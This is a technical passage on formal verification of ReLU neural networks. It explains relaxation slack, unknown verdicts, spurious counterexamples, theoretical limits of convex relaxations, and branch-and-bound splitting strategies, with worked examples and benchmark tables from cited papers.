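Even this part is avoidable if one is willing to look at several neurons together. The inequality $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$ holds for every input in the square and would make the upper bound exact, but no set of separate triangles implies it. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint inequalities of this kind for a selected subset of neurons, because doing so for all of them is expensive. (Their paper prints the denominator of the upper line as $u + l$. It should be $u - l$. For our neurons the printed version would divide by zero.)

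A neuron with a wider input range can have a smaller gap between the upper line and the ReLU. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron with inputs in $[-2,18]$ to one with inputs in $[-4,4]$. The largest gap is 1.8 for the first and 2 for the second, even though the second range is less than half as wide. A neuron that is nearly always on is nearly linear, so the upper line fits it well.

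### How slack grows

The error from ignoring dependence between neurons compounds with depth, even if no neuron is unstable. Take the first layer of the small network, which maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_1+x_2,\, x_1-x_2)$, apply it twice, and suppose that large biases keep all neurons on. The result is $(2x_1, 2x_2)$ plus a constant, so each coordinate varies by 2 in either direction. Interval bounds give a variation of 2 after one layer and 4 after two, which is twice the true value. The overestimation factor doubles with every further pair of layers and reaches 1,024 after twenty layers. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) calls this the wrapping effect, since the interval method wraps a tilted shape in a new upright box at each layer. Zonotopes, linear bounds and stars are all exact on this example.

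Wider layers make the overestimate worse. For any $n$ that is a power of two, there is an $n \times n$ matrix with entries $1$ and $-1$ that multiplies every vector by $n$ when applied twice. Interval half-widths grow by a factor of $n^2$ over the same two layers, so the bound is too wide by a factor of $n$ for each pair of layers. Trained weights are less extreme, but the overestimate has the same cause. An interval bound adds up the absolute values of all incoming weights and so ignores any cancellation between contributions.

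The gap around the ReLU compounds differently, because each range $[l,u]$ is computed from bounds that already contain slack. Suppose the next layer of the small network has the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 2.5)$, which is always off because $y$ never exceeds 2. A verifier with only the bound $y \le 3$ has to treat the neuron as unstable on $[-2.5, 0.5]$ and allow outputs up to 0.5, which the following layer may multiply by a large weight. Slack in one layer makes later triangles bigger and creates triangles for neurons that need none.

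A larger input region has both effects. Suppose the input square is centred at $(\tfrac12, 0)$ and extends by $r$ in each direction. Up to $r = \tfrac14$, both neurons stay on, $y = 2x_1$, and every method except intervals is exact. At $r = \tfrac12$ the triangle bound on $y$ is 2.25 and the true maximum is 2. At $r = 1$ they are 3.75 and 3, so doubling the side of the square triples the slack. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that splitting works because the lines fit more closely and the error falls as the region shrinks.

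Szász and Bánhelyi measured the output ranges that plain intervals give on six published ReLU networks, for two widths of the input intervals. Three of the networks have the same shape but differ in training. "Robust" means the training included inputs perturbed to cause errors, and the number in brackets is the size of the perturbation.

| Network (layers × neurons) | Output width, inputs 0.02 wide | Output width, inputs 0.1 wide | Ratio |
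|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | 4.70 | 24.31 | 5.2 |
| 3 × 100 | 9.62 | 53.41 | 5.6 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 1,088.51 | 5,385.14 | 4.9 |
| 6 × 500 | 35.15 | 315.58 | 9.0 |
| 6 × 500, robust (0.1) | 96.23 | 444.36 | 4.6 |
| 6 × 500, robust (0.3) | 29.60 | 170.57 | 5.8 |

Doubling the neurons per layer roughly doubled the output width in the two smallest networks. Making the input ranges five times wider made the output ranges about five times wider in most cases and nine times wider in one. Depth alone does not predict the width, since the six-layer networks have far narrower bounds than the four-layer one, which has twice as many neurons per layer and different weights. These widths include the network's true variation as well as slack, but an output range of over 1,000 from inputs that vary by 0.02 is probably mostly slack.

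The same paper reports that keeping linear expressions cuts the average width from 210 to 0.41 for the narrower inputs. Keeping them surely reduces the width, but the size of the improvement is doubtful. The paper tests two versions, "symbolic" and "affine", whose formulas for the ReLU step describe the same parallelogram, so the widths should agree up to rounding. For the 4 × 1,024 network with the wider inputs, however, it lists 4.85 for one and 843.41 for the other, so at least one of the programs must differ from its description.

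DeepZ proved robustness for fewer images as the input region grew. On a robustly trained digit classifier with 34,688 hidden neurons, it succeeded for 97% of images when pixels could change by up to 0.1, for 79% at 0.2 and for 37% at 0.3. The average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds. Some of the lost proofs must be due to slack and some may be due to real counterexamples, but the percentages don't show how many are due to each.

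## The unknown result: why a failed outer check settles little

When part of an outer set $O$ lies outside the allowed region $Y$, we face what Liang and colleagues call the *unknown dilemma*. The points of $O$ outside $Y$ may include real outputs from $R(X)$, or they may all belong to the slack $O \setminus R(X)$, and we can't tell which from the outer set alone.

### Inside, outside or across the boundary

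An outer set can lie in three positions relative to $Y$:

- If $O$ lies inside $Y$, the property holds.
- If $O$ and $Y$ have no point in common, every input in $X$ is a counterexample, because its output is somewhere in $O$.
- If $O$ lies partly inside $Y$ and partly outside, the verdict is "unknown".

In the small network, the true range of $y$ is $[0,2]$ and the triangle methods give $[0,3]$. If a property required $y \ge 4$, the outer set would be disjoint from $Y$, which would prove that every input violates the property. Property A requires $y \le 2.5$ and property B requires $y \le 1.5$. The interval $[0,3]$ crosses both limits, so the check returns "unknown" for both, although A holds and B is violated.

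Any upper bound between 2 and 2.5 would prove A, but no outer set can settle B, because even the exact range $[0,2]$ crosses 1.5. A person who knew that the bound 2 was exact could conclude that B fails, but an outer-set method does not record whether the network attains its bounds. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) makes this explicit in its setup, where a linear program returns the best bound its constraints allow but does not show whether a real output reaches it.

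An outer set rarely lies entirely outside $Y$, since a network that violates a property will usually still give acceptable outputs on much of the input region. Liang and colleagues ran zonotopes, DeepPoly's linear bounds and approximate stars on 44 ACAS Xu problems, and all three methods returned "unknown" on every problem. Marabou, a complete solver that grew out of Reluplex, found that 43 of the properties were violated and one held. On the 43 violated properties, an outer set could have given a verdict only by lying entirely outside $Y$. The test therefore contained just one problem of the kind these methods are meant for, and it provides very little evidence of how often they fail on properties that hold.

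### Spurious counterexamples

A linear program that maximises $y$ over the approximate star also returns a point where the maximum occurs. For the small network, one such point is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$, with $y = 3$. The network cannot produce this point, because both neurons output 1 at the input $(1,0)$. The point violates property A only in the relaxed problem, so it is a *spurious counterexample*.

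Its input part, $(1,0)$, is still an ordinary input, so one can run the network on it. The output is 2, which exceeds 1.5 and so violates property B, resolving that unknown. It does not exceed 2.5, so property A stays unknown. The test takes only one run of the network, which is very little computation compared with the linear program that produced the point.

A run that finds no violation does not prove that the property holds. On the input square, $y - x_1$ equals the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$, so it ranges over $[0,1]$. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 2, which the relaxed problem attains at every input. Suppose the property requires $y - x_1 \le 0.5$. The solver may return the origin as its maximiser, where the real value is 0, so the test finds no violation even though the input $(0,1)$ gives 1. The relaxed maximiser is a hint about where to look, and its usefulness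 depends on how the slack varies over the input region.

The annual tool competition checks reported counterexamples in the same way. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the organisers discard the outputs a tool reports and rerun the network on the input.

### Limits of interval bounds

Tighter bounds cannot settle a property like B, which some inputs violate and others satisfy. They can settle a property that every input violates. For example, the result for the requirement $y \ge 2.5$ is unknown with the bounds $[0,3]$, but the bounds $[0,2]$ prove that every input violates it. Tighter bounds are mainly useful for proving properties that hold, for which an exact bound is always enough. Whether a relaxation can reach the exact bound depends on the relaxation and the network.

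For intervals there is a very small example. The network

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = 1 - |x|$$

is meant to give a positive output near $0$ and a negative output near $-2$ and $2$. It does so perfectly, with the sign changing exactly halfway between the points. On the region $[-r,r]$ each ReLU output lies in $[0,r]$, so intervals give $f$ the range $[1-2r,\,1]$. The lower bound is positive only for $r < \tfrac12$, whereas the true minimum, $1-r$, is positive for every $r < 1$. For radii from ½ up to 1, the property holds and the interval check returns "unknown".

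Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no ReLU network, whatever its weights or shape, lets interval analysis prove the right sign at every radius below 1 around all three of these points. Suppose that a network has the right sign at every distance below 1 from each point. It is continuous, so it must be 0 at both $-1$ and $1$. Their main theorem implies that when a network takes the same value at both ends of an interval, interval analysis of some strictly smaller interval inside it gives a range that includes that value. So at some radius below 1, the computed range around the middle point includes 0, and the proof fails.

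The result depends on the regions extending to the midpoints. Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function. Some network can therefore be proved correct at radius 0.99, though it may be large. They present their result as explaining why provably robust image classifiers are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. That seems too strong, because practical classifiers do not need proofs that reach the exact midpoint between two classes.

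Their result for networks with one hidden layer holds even when the regions do not touch. It concerns points at $2, 4, 6, \dots$ with alternating labels, and networks that output exactly $1$ or $-1$ at those points. For any radius $\alpha$ up to 1, interval analysis cannot prove any such one-layer network correct within distance $\alpha$ of every point if there are at least $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points. That is nine points at $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and 25 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Mirman and colleagues explicitly construct one-layer networks that are robust on these points, so the obstacle is the proof method.

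The triangle relaxation gives the exact lower bound on $f(x) = 1-|x|$. The upper lines for the two neurons are $\tfrac12(x+r)$ and $\tfrac12(-x+r)$, which add up to $r$, so the lower bound is $1-r$.

### The barrier for single neurons

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved that even the triangle, the most precise convex relaxation of a single neuron, cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes certain convex, monotone functions of several variables, such as the maximum of two numbers. Mao and colleagues work through the natural network for this maximum, $\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs in $[0,1]$. The triangle bounds the ReLU above by $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+\tfrac12$, so the upper bound on the output is 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

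*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts the linear-programming relaxations of the time into one framework, in which a method replaces each activation function separately with a convex region. For a ReLU, the smallest such region is the triangle. No method in the framework can therefore give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses triangles everywhere and also computes the range of every hidden neuron with such linear programs. This limit applies to DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly. The paper also proves that two common dual formulations of the problem have the same optimum, so they are subject to the same limit.

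Testing whether the limit matters in practice took a lot of computation, because the best linear program has to be solved afresh for every neuron. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. The table shows some of their results for handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. "Attacked" is the share of test images that the network misclassifies outright or after a small change found by a gradient-based attack. "Not proved" is the share for which the best linear program fails to prove robustness. The last column gives the difference between them, which is the share that stays unknown.

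| Training | Pixel change | Test error | Attacked | Not proved | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 65.70% | 45.33% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 10.04% | 5.87% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 61.59% | 45.73% |
| For verifiability | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 17.24% | 3.85% |
| For verifiability | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 60.17% | 2.88% |

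For the network trained on attacked images, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the best relaxation left 61.59% of images without a proof, and one that needs much less computation left 71.34%. An exact solver with a one-hour limit showed that at most 34.37% of the images can fail. So in at least 27 of the best relaxation's 46 percentage points of unknowns, the network is robust but the relaxation is too loose to prove it. On the remaining unknown images, the network may or may not be robust.

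Salman and colleagues also measured the largest perturbation each method could prove safe, though on only ten images per dataset. For digit classifiers trained normally or on attacked images, the smallest perturbation with which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest one the relaxations could prove safe.

Training for verifiability greatly reduces the share of unknowns. In the last two rows of the table, where training minimised a bound from a relaxation of this kind, the share fell below 4%. At a pixel change of 0.1, ordinary accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than with training on attacked images. At 0.3, the network misclassified 39% of unaltered images, so the low share of unknowns is not very impressive. These figures date from 2019 and come from small networks, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

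The barrier applies only to single-neuron relaxations that, like the triangle, relate a neuron's output only to the weighted sum that enters it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a tighter relaxation that gets past the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. One way to do this is to relate the output to each incoming value separately. In the example of the maximum, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ never exceeds $1-x_2$, and adding this inequality lowers the upper bound from 1.5 to 1. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm built on the new relaxation outperformed the strongest possible algorithm that stays within the barrier.

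### Relaxations over several neurons

Relaxations over several neurons add joint inequalities such as $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, which proves property A in the small network. No method that relaxes one layer at a time can be more precise than one that uses each layer's *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains every possible pair of the layer's input and output. Finding this hull takes far too much computation for large networks.

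Mao and colleagues proved that even this is not enough. In their example, two inputs range over $[-1,1]$ and the network computes

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5),$$

$$f = |u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|,$$

where each absolute value takes two more ReLUs. The pairs $(u_1,u_2)$ that occur form a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, plus two spikes along the axes that end at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. On this set $f$ is never less than 1. But a convex set that contains the tips of both spikes also contains the point halfway between them, $(1,1)$, where $f = 0$. Later layers cannot remove that point, because a layer-by-layer relaxation has no inequality that connects them to the original inputs. The lower bound on $f$ is therefore at most 0, and a property such as $f \ge 0.5$ holds but stays unknown.

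The relaxed minimum at $(1,1)$ corresponds to the input $(-1,0)$. Running the network on that input gives $u_1 = u_2 = 0.5$ and $f = 1$. This shows that the counterexample is spurious, but it does not prove the property.

Mao and colleagues scale the weights of such a network to show that the error has no upper limit. For every input polytope and every number $T$, there is a ReLU network for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation misses the true minimum by at least $T$. Treating several consecutive layers together does not limit the error if each group covers only a fixed fraction of the network's depth, however close that fraction is to 1. They prove this by inserting extra layers that pass values on unchanged, until no group is long enough to connect the part that creates the spikes to the part that computes $f$. A relaxation that covers all the layers at once gives exact bounds, but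 computing it is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues have formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

These theorems show that every such relaxation fails badly on *some* network, but not how well it does on a network that someone wants to verify. However, every ReLU network can be rewritten as one that computes the same function on the input region and that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Unfortunately, the construction uses the exact bounds, so one would have to compute them before rewriting the network. A more practical way to get exact bounds from relaxations is to split the input region into parts.

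Computing time limits the use of joint inequalities long before these theorems do. Shmuel and Katz give a small example in which DeepPoly bounds an output by $[-0.15,\, 40.1]$ and the property requires it to be non-negative. Eight joint inequalities over two neurons raise the lower bound to 0.1, which changes the result from unknown to proved. They tested the idea in Marabou on 344 robustness problems for digit classifiers with various activation functions, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per problem. Marabou solved 202 of them with DeepPoly's bounds. It solved 301 when its initial bounds included joint inequalities for a few selected neurons, but only 94 when they included joint inequalities for nearly all neurons. The last version had the most inequalities but took so long to compute them that it often ran out of time.

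### Slack, timeouts and numerical failure

An unsolved problem in that experiment is a different kind of unknown from an outer set that crosses the boundary of $Y$, but results tables often give both the same label. In the ACAS Xu comparison by Liang and colleagues, zonotopes returned "unknown" for property 2 on all 36 networks, in a total of 0.87 seconds. NNV's exact star analysis has six unknowns on the same property, with a time limit of 12 hours. The zonotope computation had finished, so running it for longer would not change the result. Resolving an unknown that comes from slack requires tighter bounds, a split into smaller problems, or a search for real violations, for instance with inner sets.

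A timeout means only that the program needed more time than it had. A faster program may well settle the same problem. Reluplex reached its 12-hour limit on properties 7 and 8, but Marabou found violations of both, in 4,847 and 3,761 seconds. A timeout is therefore not even weak evidence that the property holds.

Numerical failure is less common in the literature but harder to interpret. Suppose we ask whether $y \le 2$ in the small network. The property holds, with equality along a whole edge of the input square. A verifier that allows for rounding errors has to round its upper bound upwards, perhaps to 2.0000001, so it cannot return "holds", even if its method would be exact without rounding. Neither more time nor a tighter relaxation helps. Higher precision can shrink the margin, and exact rational arithmetic would remove it but be considerably slower.

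Rounding can also cast doubt on a counterexample. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues for the first time found inputs that violated a property on the hardware where a tool had run but not on the machine that checked the result. They scored the competition twice, once accepting only violations that reappeared exactly and once with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. When a violation is that small, whether the property holds may depend on which machine runs the network, and the mathematical definition of $N(x)$ no longer determines what the deployed system will do.

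The competition gives zero points for a timeout, a runtime error or an "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong verdict. This is a sensible way to discourage guessing, but it means a tool's score does not show whether its missing verdicts came from loose bounds, slow code or rounding.

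## Splitting the problem until every part is decided

Slack shrinks when the input region gets smaller and when fewer neurons are unstable. *Branch and bound*, the most widely used remedy for unknown results, exploits this by dividing a problem into cases, computing an outer bound for each, and further dividing any case whose result is still unknown. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several older solvers, including Reluplex, are special cases of this method.

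### The loop

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute an outer bound for it.
2. If the bound satisfies the property, close the case.
3. Otherwise, find the input at which the bound is worst and run the network on it. If the real output is bad, return "violated" with that input as the counterexample.
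4. If the real output is acceptable, split the case in two and add both parts to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the verdict is "holds", which is sound because the cases together cover the whole input region. The verdict "violated" is sound because step 3 checks every candidate on the network itself.

There are two common ways to split. *Input splitting* cuts the input box in half along one coordinate. *Neuron splitting* picks an unstable neuron and creates one case with $z_j \ge 0$ and another with $z_j \le 0$. The neuron's ReLU is affine in each of these cases, so it no longer needs a triangle. (The two cases overlap where $z_j = 0$, which does no harm.)

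Neuron splitting settles property A of the small network, $y \le 2.5$, in five nodes. Each node of the search tree is one case:

| Node | Case | Upper bound on $y$ | Maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole square | $x_1 + 2$ | 3 | split on $z_1$ |
| 2 | $z_1 \le 0$ | $\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1$ | 2 | closed |
| 3 | $z_1 \ge 0$ | $\tfrac32x_1 + \tfrac12x_2 + 1$ | 3 | split on $z_2$ |
| 4 | $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \ge 0$ | $2x_1$ | 2 | closed |
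| 5 | $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \le 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | closed |

At node 1 the bound is worst along the whole edge $x_1 = 1$, and at node 3 it is worst at $(1,1)$. The network outputs 2 at all these inputs, so they are spurious counterexamples to A and the search continues. After node 5 the list is empty, so the property holds.

Property B requires $y \le 1.5$, so the same test ends the search at node 1, because the candidate $(1,-1)$ gives $y = 2$, a real violation. A verifier that skipped step 3 would continue down the same tree. At node 4 no unstable neuron is left, so the bound $2x_1$ is the network's exact output. Its maximum over the case, reached for instance at $(1,0)$, is also a real violation.

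### Why neuron splitting terminates

Each neuron split fixes the state of one more unstable neuron. If $n$ neurons are unstable at the start, the network is affine on each case after at most $n$ splits along any path. A linear program that includes the split constraints then gives the exact maximum, so the case is either verified or yields a counterexample. Neuron splitting therefore decides every property in exact arithmetic, given enough time.

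In the worst case no path closes early, and the tree has $2^n$ leaves and $2^{n+1}-1$ nodes. The node count is almost twice the largest number of pieces in the exact method, because the verifier also computes a bound at every inner node. Branch and bound saves work only when many cases close well before all their neurons are fixed. The small network could have needed seven nodes, but it needed only five because node 2 closed with $z_2$ still unstable.

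Input splitting has no such limit on its depth. It also proves property A in five nodes. Halving the square at $x_1 = 0$ gives triangle bounds of 1.33 and 2.67, and halving the right part again at $x_1 = \tfrac12$ gives 1.8 and 2.4. But input splitting never terminates on the property $y \le 2$, which holds with no margin. Every box with a corner at $(1,1)$ contains inputs on both sides of the line $x_1 = x_2$, so $z_2$ is unstable on it. At that corner the network outputs exactly 2, but the upper line for the second neuron is slightly above the neuron's true output, so the bound exceeds 2 however small the box is. The neuron tree above proves $y \le 2$ with no extra nodes. Input splitting does terminate on any property that holds with a positive margin, because the gap goes to zero as the boxes shrink.

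### When each kind of split works better

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. A smaller input box tightens the range of every neuron, whereas fixing the state of a neuron in a late layer does little to tighten the ranges in earlier layers. Each half of a split box also always contains inputs, while a combination of neuron states may match none.

Bunel and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on 188 ACAS Xu problems, which have five inputs. Their best method, BaBSB, halves the range of whichever input most improves a quick estimate of the bound. It solved 185 problems within an hour each, while Reluplex solved 149 within two hours. The kind of split explains only part of the gap. They used a faster commercial solver for their own linear programs, and when they halved the longest side of the box instead, the result was only slightly better than with neuron splitting. Most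 of the gain came from choosing the input well and from recomputing all the hidden ranges after each split. Computing these better bounds took 1.81 seconds per node, against 0.0015 for Planet, an older neuron-splitting solver, but the search needed so many fewer nodes that the total time fell.

Splitting input ranges works less well for images. A digit image has 784 pixels, and halving the range of one pixel hardly changes the bounds, while halving every range once would produce $2^{784}$ boxes. On a digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, BaBSB solved only a few of the easy problems within 100 seconds. Neuron splitting with fully recomputed ranges solved none, because each node took too long. BaBSR, the method that worked, also splits neurons but uses looser hidden ranges that are quick to compute.

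Input splitting can do worse than other methods even when a network has few inputs. Bunel and colleagues also built networks with 5 to 25 inputs in which the neurons in a layer are strongly correlated, and the two input-splitting methods did worst on these networks.

A verifier can also split both neurons and inputs. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) run a neuron-splitting search for up to five seconds. If it times out, they halve the widest input range and search each half with a time limit 1.5 times as long.

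### Constraints that come with a split

A neuron split also restricts the inputs, and a bound that ignores this restriction can be very loose. When both neurons of the small network are on, $y = 2x_1$. CROWN bounds this function over the whole input box and gets $y \ge -2$, although a sum of two ReLUs is never negative. The case contains only inputs with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, where the minimum is 0. If the property were $y \ge -0.5$, a verifier using only the CROWN bound could not prove it in this case and would have no neuron left to split.

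Linear programs can include the constraints directly but are slow. *Beta-CROWN* instead moves them into the function being minimised. For any $\beta_1, \beta_2 \ge 0$, every input in the case satisfies

$$y \;\ge\; 2x_1 - \beta_1(x_1 + x_2) - \beta_2(x_1 - x_2),$$

because both subtracted terms are non-negative there. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$ the right-hand side is zero everywhere, so even its minimum over the full box gives the exact bound. The method, β-CROWN, adds such multipliers at every layer of the backward pass and improves them by gradient steps, together with the slopes $\alpha$. As with the slopes, every permitted value gives a sound bound.

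If no input satisfies the constraints of a case, suitable multipliers raise the bound without limit, and the case needs no further splitting. Plain CROWN cannot detect many of these empty cases, so branch and bound keeps splitting them. With β-CROWN, branch and bound ran up to three orders of magnitude faster than with linear programs.

The same constraints could tighten the ranges of all the hidden neurons, which would make every remaining triangle smaller. Optimising every range in each case takes too long, so verifiers have usually computed the ranges once at the start and kept them. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster way to update them, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. Its simpler algorithm, relaxed clipping, uses the constraints to shrink the input box and then evaluates the stored linear bounds of the hidden neurons on the smaller box.

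Relaxed clipping can prove property A without splitting. The root bound is $y \le x_1 + 2$, so an input that violates A must have $x_1 > 0.5$. The verifier can therefore keep only the box $[\tfrac12,1] \times [-1,1]$. Each neuron's input now ranges over $[-\tfrac12,2]$. The two upper lines then add up to $1.6x_1 + 0.8$, which lowers the bound on $y$ from 3 to 2.4.

For one constraint, a short formula gives the new side of the box in each coordinate. In an example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, updating the ranges this way took 0.3 seconds per case, while recomputing them in full could take 10 seconds.

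The second algorithm, complete clipping, applies the constraints directly to each hidden neuron, using multipliers as in β-CROWN. With a single constraint, the bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of one multiplier. It has kinks where the coefficient of some input changes sign, so the program sorts these values and picks the best. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues compared this with the linear-programming solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds, both with a mean error below 0.001.

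In the best result, on some benchmarks, clipping removed 96% of the cases from the search. The typical reduction was smaller, but the example of property A makes it plausible that clipping can replace whole levels of a tree.

### Choosing the neuron

The choice of neuron greatly affects the size of the tree. A bad choice enlarges the tree most when it is near the root, because the wasted split carries over to both halves. BaBSR estimates how much splitting a given neuron would improve the bound. Its score combines the effect of the neuron's bias with the largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU, weighted by the neuron's coefficient in the bound. One backward pass computes the scores of all neurons. The estimate fails on strongly correlated layers because it ignores how the split would affect other neurons.

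Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), the usual rule in α,β-CROWN, tries splitting each of the neurons with the best BaBSR scores and computes the resulting bounds before choosing one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks two splits ahead, but only near the top of the tree, and then returns to a rule that needs less computation. In Marabou, this raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235 on one benchmark, but made little difference on most of the digit classifiers. In α,β-CROWN, it solved at most one more problem per benchmark and cut the average time by 15 to 24% on properties that hold and need splitting. Looking ahead wastes time on easy problems. One took 0.22 seconds without it and 2.48 with it, whereas a hard one fell from 538 seconds to 66.

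Li and colleagues (March 2026) use the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split. Take their earlier pair of neurons, with inputs in $[-2,18]$ and $[-4,4]$, and suppose the counterexample gives the first neuron the input 8 and the second the input 0. The upper lines are then too high by 1 and 2, respectively. Splitting the second neuron removes the larger error, whereas a rule based on width would split the first.

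Finding the candidate takes almost no computation, because it is the corner of the input box where the backward pass has already evaluated its linear bound. Each neuron's score is its gap at that point times the size of its coefficient in the bound. Li and colleagues count only the neurons where the bound uses the upper line, since α,β-CROWN can already adjust the slope of the lower line without a split. At node 1 of the small network, the candidate $(1,-1)$ gives a gap of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, so the rule splits on $z_1$, as in the table above.

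They tested the rule in α,β-CROWN on three classifiers of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and one of handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives the mean number of branches and mean time in seconds.

| Benchmark | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
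| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

The drop from 1,699 branches to 8 saved less than three seconds per problem, and the median problem needed only one branch to begin with. On the Wide network the mean rose by more than half even though the median fell from 5 to 4, so a few hard problems must have become much harder. Li and colleagues present FSB as a reference rather than a direct competitor because it does more work per node. The new rule improves on BaBSR for some networks, but FSB still had the lowest mean time on three of the four benchmarks, so the new rule is not yet a reason to give up FSB.

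The ablation tests are better evidence of why the rule works. Replacing the coefficients of the relaxed bound with gradients of the real network raised the mean number of branches on the Deep network from 8 to 310,939. A split has to tighten the relaxation, and the real gradient at one point, which is zero through every neuron that is off, contains little information about which split would do that.

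### The order of the search

To show that a property holds, the verifier has to prove it for every case, so if the splits are fixed, the order in which it examines the cases does not affect the size of the tree. The order matters when the property is violated, because one counterexample ends the search. Bunel and colleagues always take the case with the worst bound next. This is a sensible guess about where a violation might be, although a bad bound may be due entirely to a loose over-approximation.

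Ren, Zhang and colleagues save time by skipping nodes along a path (*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, July 2026). Bounds usually improve with each split, so a path typically starts with a run of unknown cases and ends with the first one that closes. An ordinary search computes a bound for every case on the path. The first version of their method, BMiner, computes a bound with one extra neuron fixed, then with two, four, eight and so on, until a case closes. It then finds the first closing case by repeatedly halving the interval between the last failure and the first success. If that case is at depth 30, the search needs 11 bounds instead of 31.

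The proof stays sound because closing a deep case settles only that case. At each split along the path, the half that the search did not follow goes back on the list. Finding the *first* closing case still helps, because closing a case at depth 10 leaves ten such halves to check, instead of the twenty left at depth 20.

The bounds do not always improve, because α,β-CROWN optimises its slopes afresh in each case and may end up with a worse bound than before. Ren and colleagues found that the bounds never got worse at any step on at least 97% of the paths for four of five networks, and on 72% of the paths for the fifth.

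The second version of BMiner estimates where the path will close by extending the bounds it has already seen in a straight line to zero. On 500 problems from five networks, the doubling version saved about 4% of α,β-CROWN's time on average, while the estimating version saved 17 to 29%, depending on the network. The largest saving was 44.7%. In the worst case, BMiner took 16.7% longer, because it has to compute extra bounds to correct an estimate that overshoots. The gains come from long paths, so BMiner can skip little in a tree where most cases close after a few splits.

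### Learning from closed cases

When a case closes, no counterexample has that combination of neuron states. A verifier can record this as a *conflict*, a set of on/off choices that rules out a violation. The conflict is useful later only if the verifier can shorten it, because every other case in the tree already differs from the complete list of choices in at least one neuron.

Node 5 of the small tree has the first neuron on and the second off. Its bound of 2 does not depend on whether the first neuron is on, because with the second neuron off, $y$ equals the first neuron's output, which never exceeds 2. The conflict therefore shortens to "second neuron off". In a larger network, this would close every case in the tree with that neuron off.

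Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, describe how the two main verifiers do this. Marabou takes the proof that a case is impossible and keeps only the choices that the proof used. α,β-CROWN turns conflicts into *cutting planes*, extra linear inequalities that remove part of the slack and no real counterexample. Let $r_j$ be 1 if neuron $j$ is on and 0 if it is off. A conflict with on-choices $R_+$ and off-choices $R_-$ becomes

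$$\sum_{j \in R_+} r_j - \sum_{j \in R_-} r_j \;\le\; |R_+| - 1,$$

which fails only when all the choices occur together. For the conflict "second neuron off" it reads $r_2 \ge 1$. The relaxation lets $r_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, so the inequality can tighten bounds even in cases where the verifier has not yet split on those neurons.

Davis and Wu add a step before the search, in which they fix each unstable neuron on and then off and run a quick bound computation each time. If one state is impossible, the neuron must be in the other. If a state forces a second neuron on or off, they record the implication. A solver for true/false formulas then combines these facts with the conflicts found during the search, closes cases that contradict them, and shortens new conflicts.

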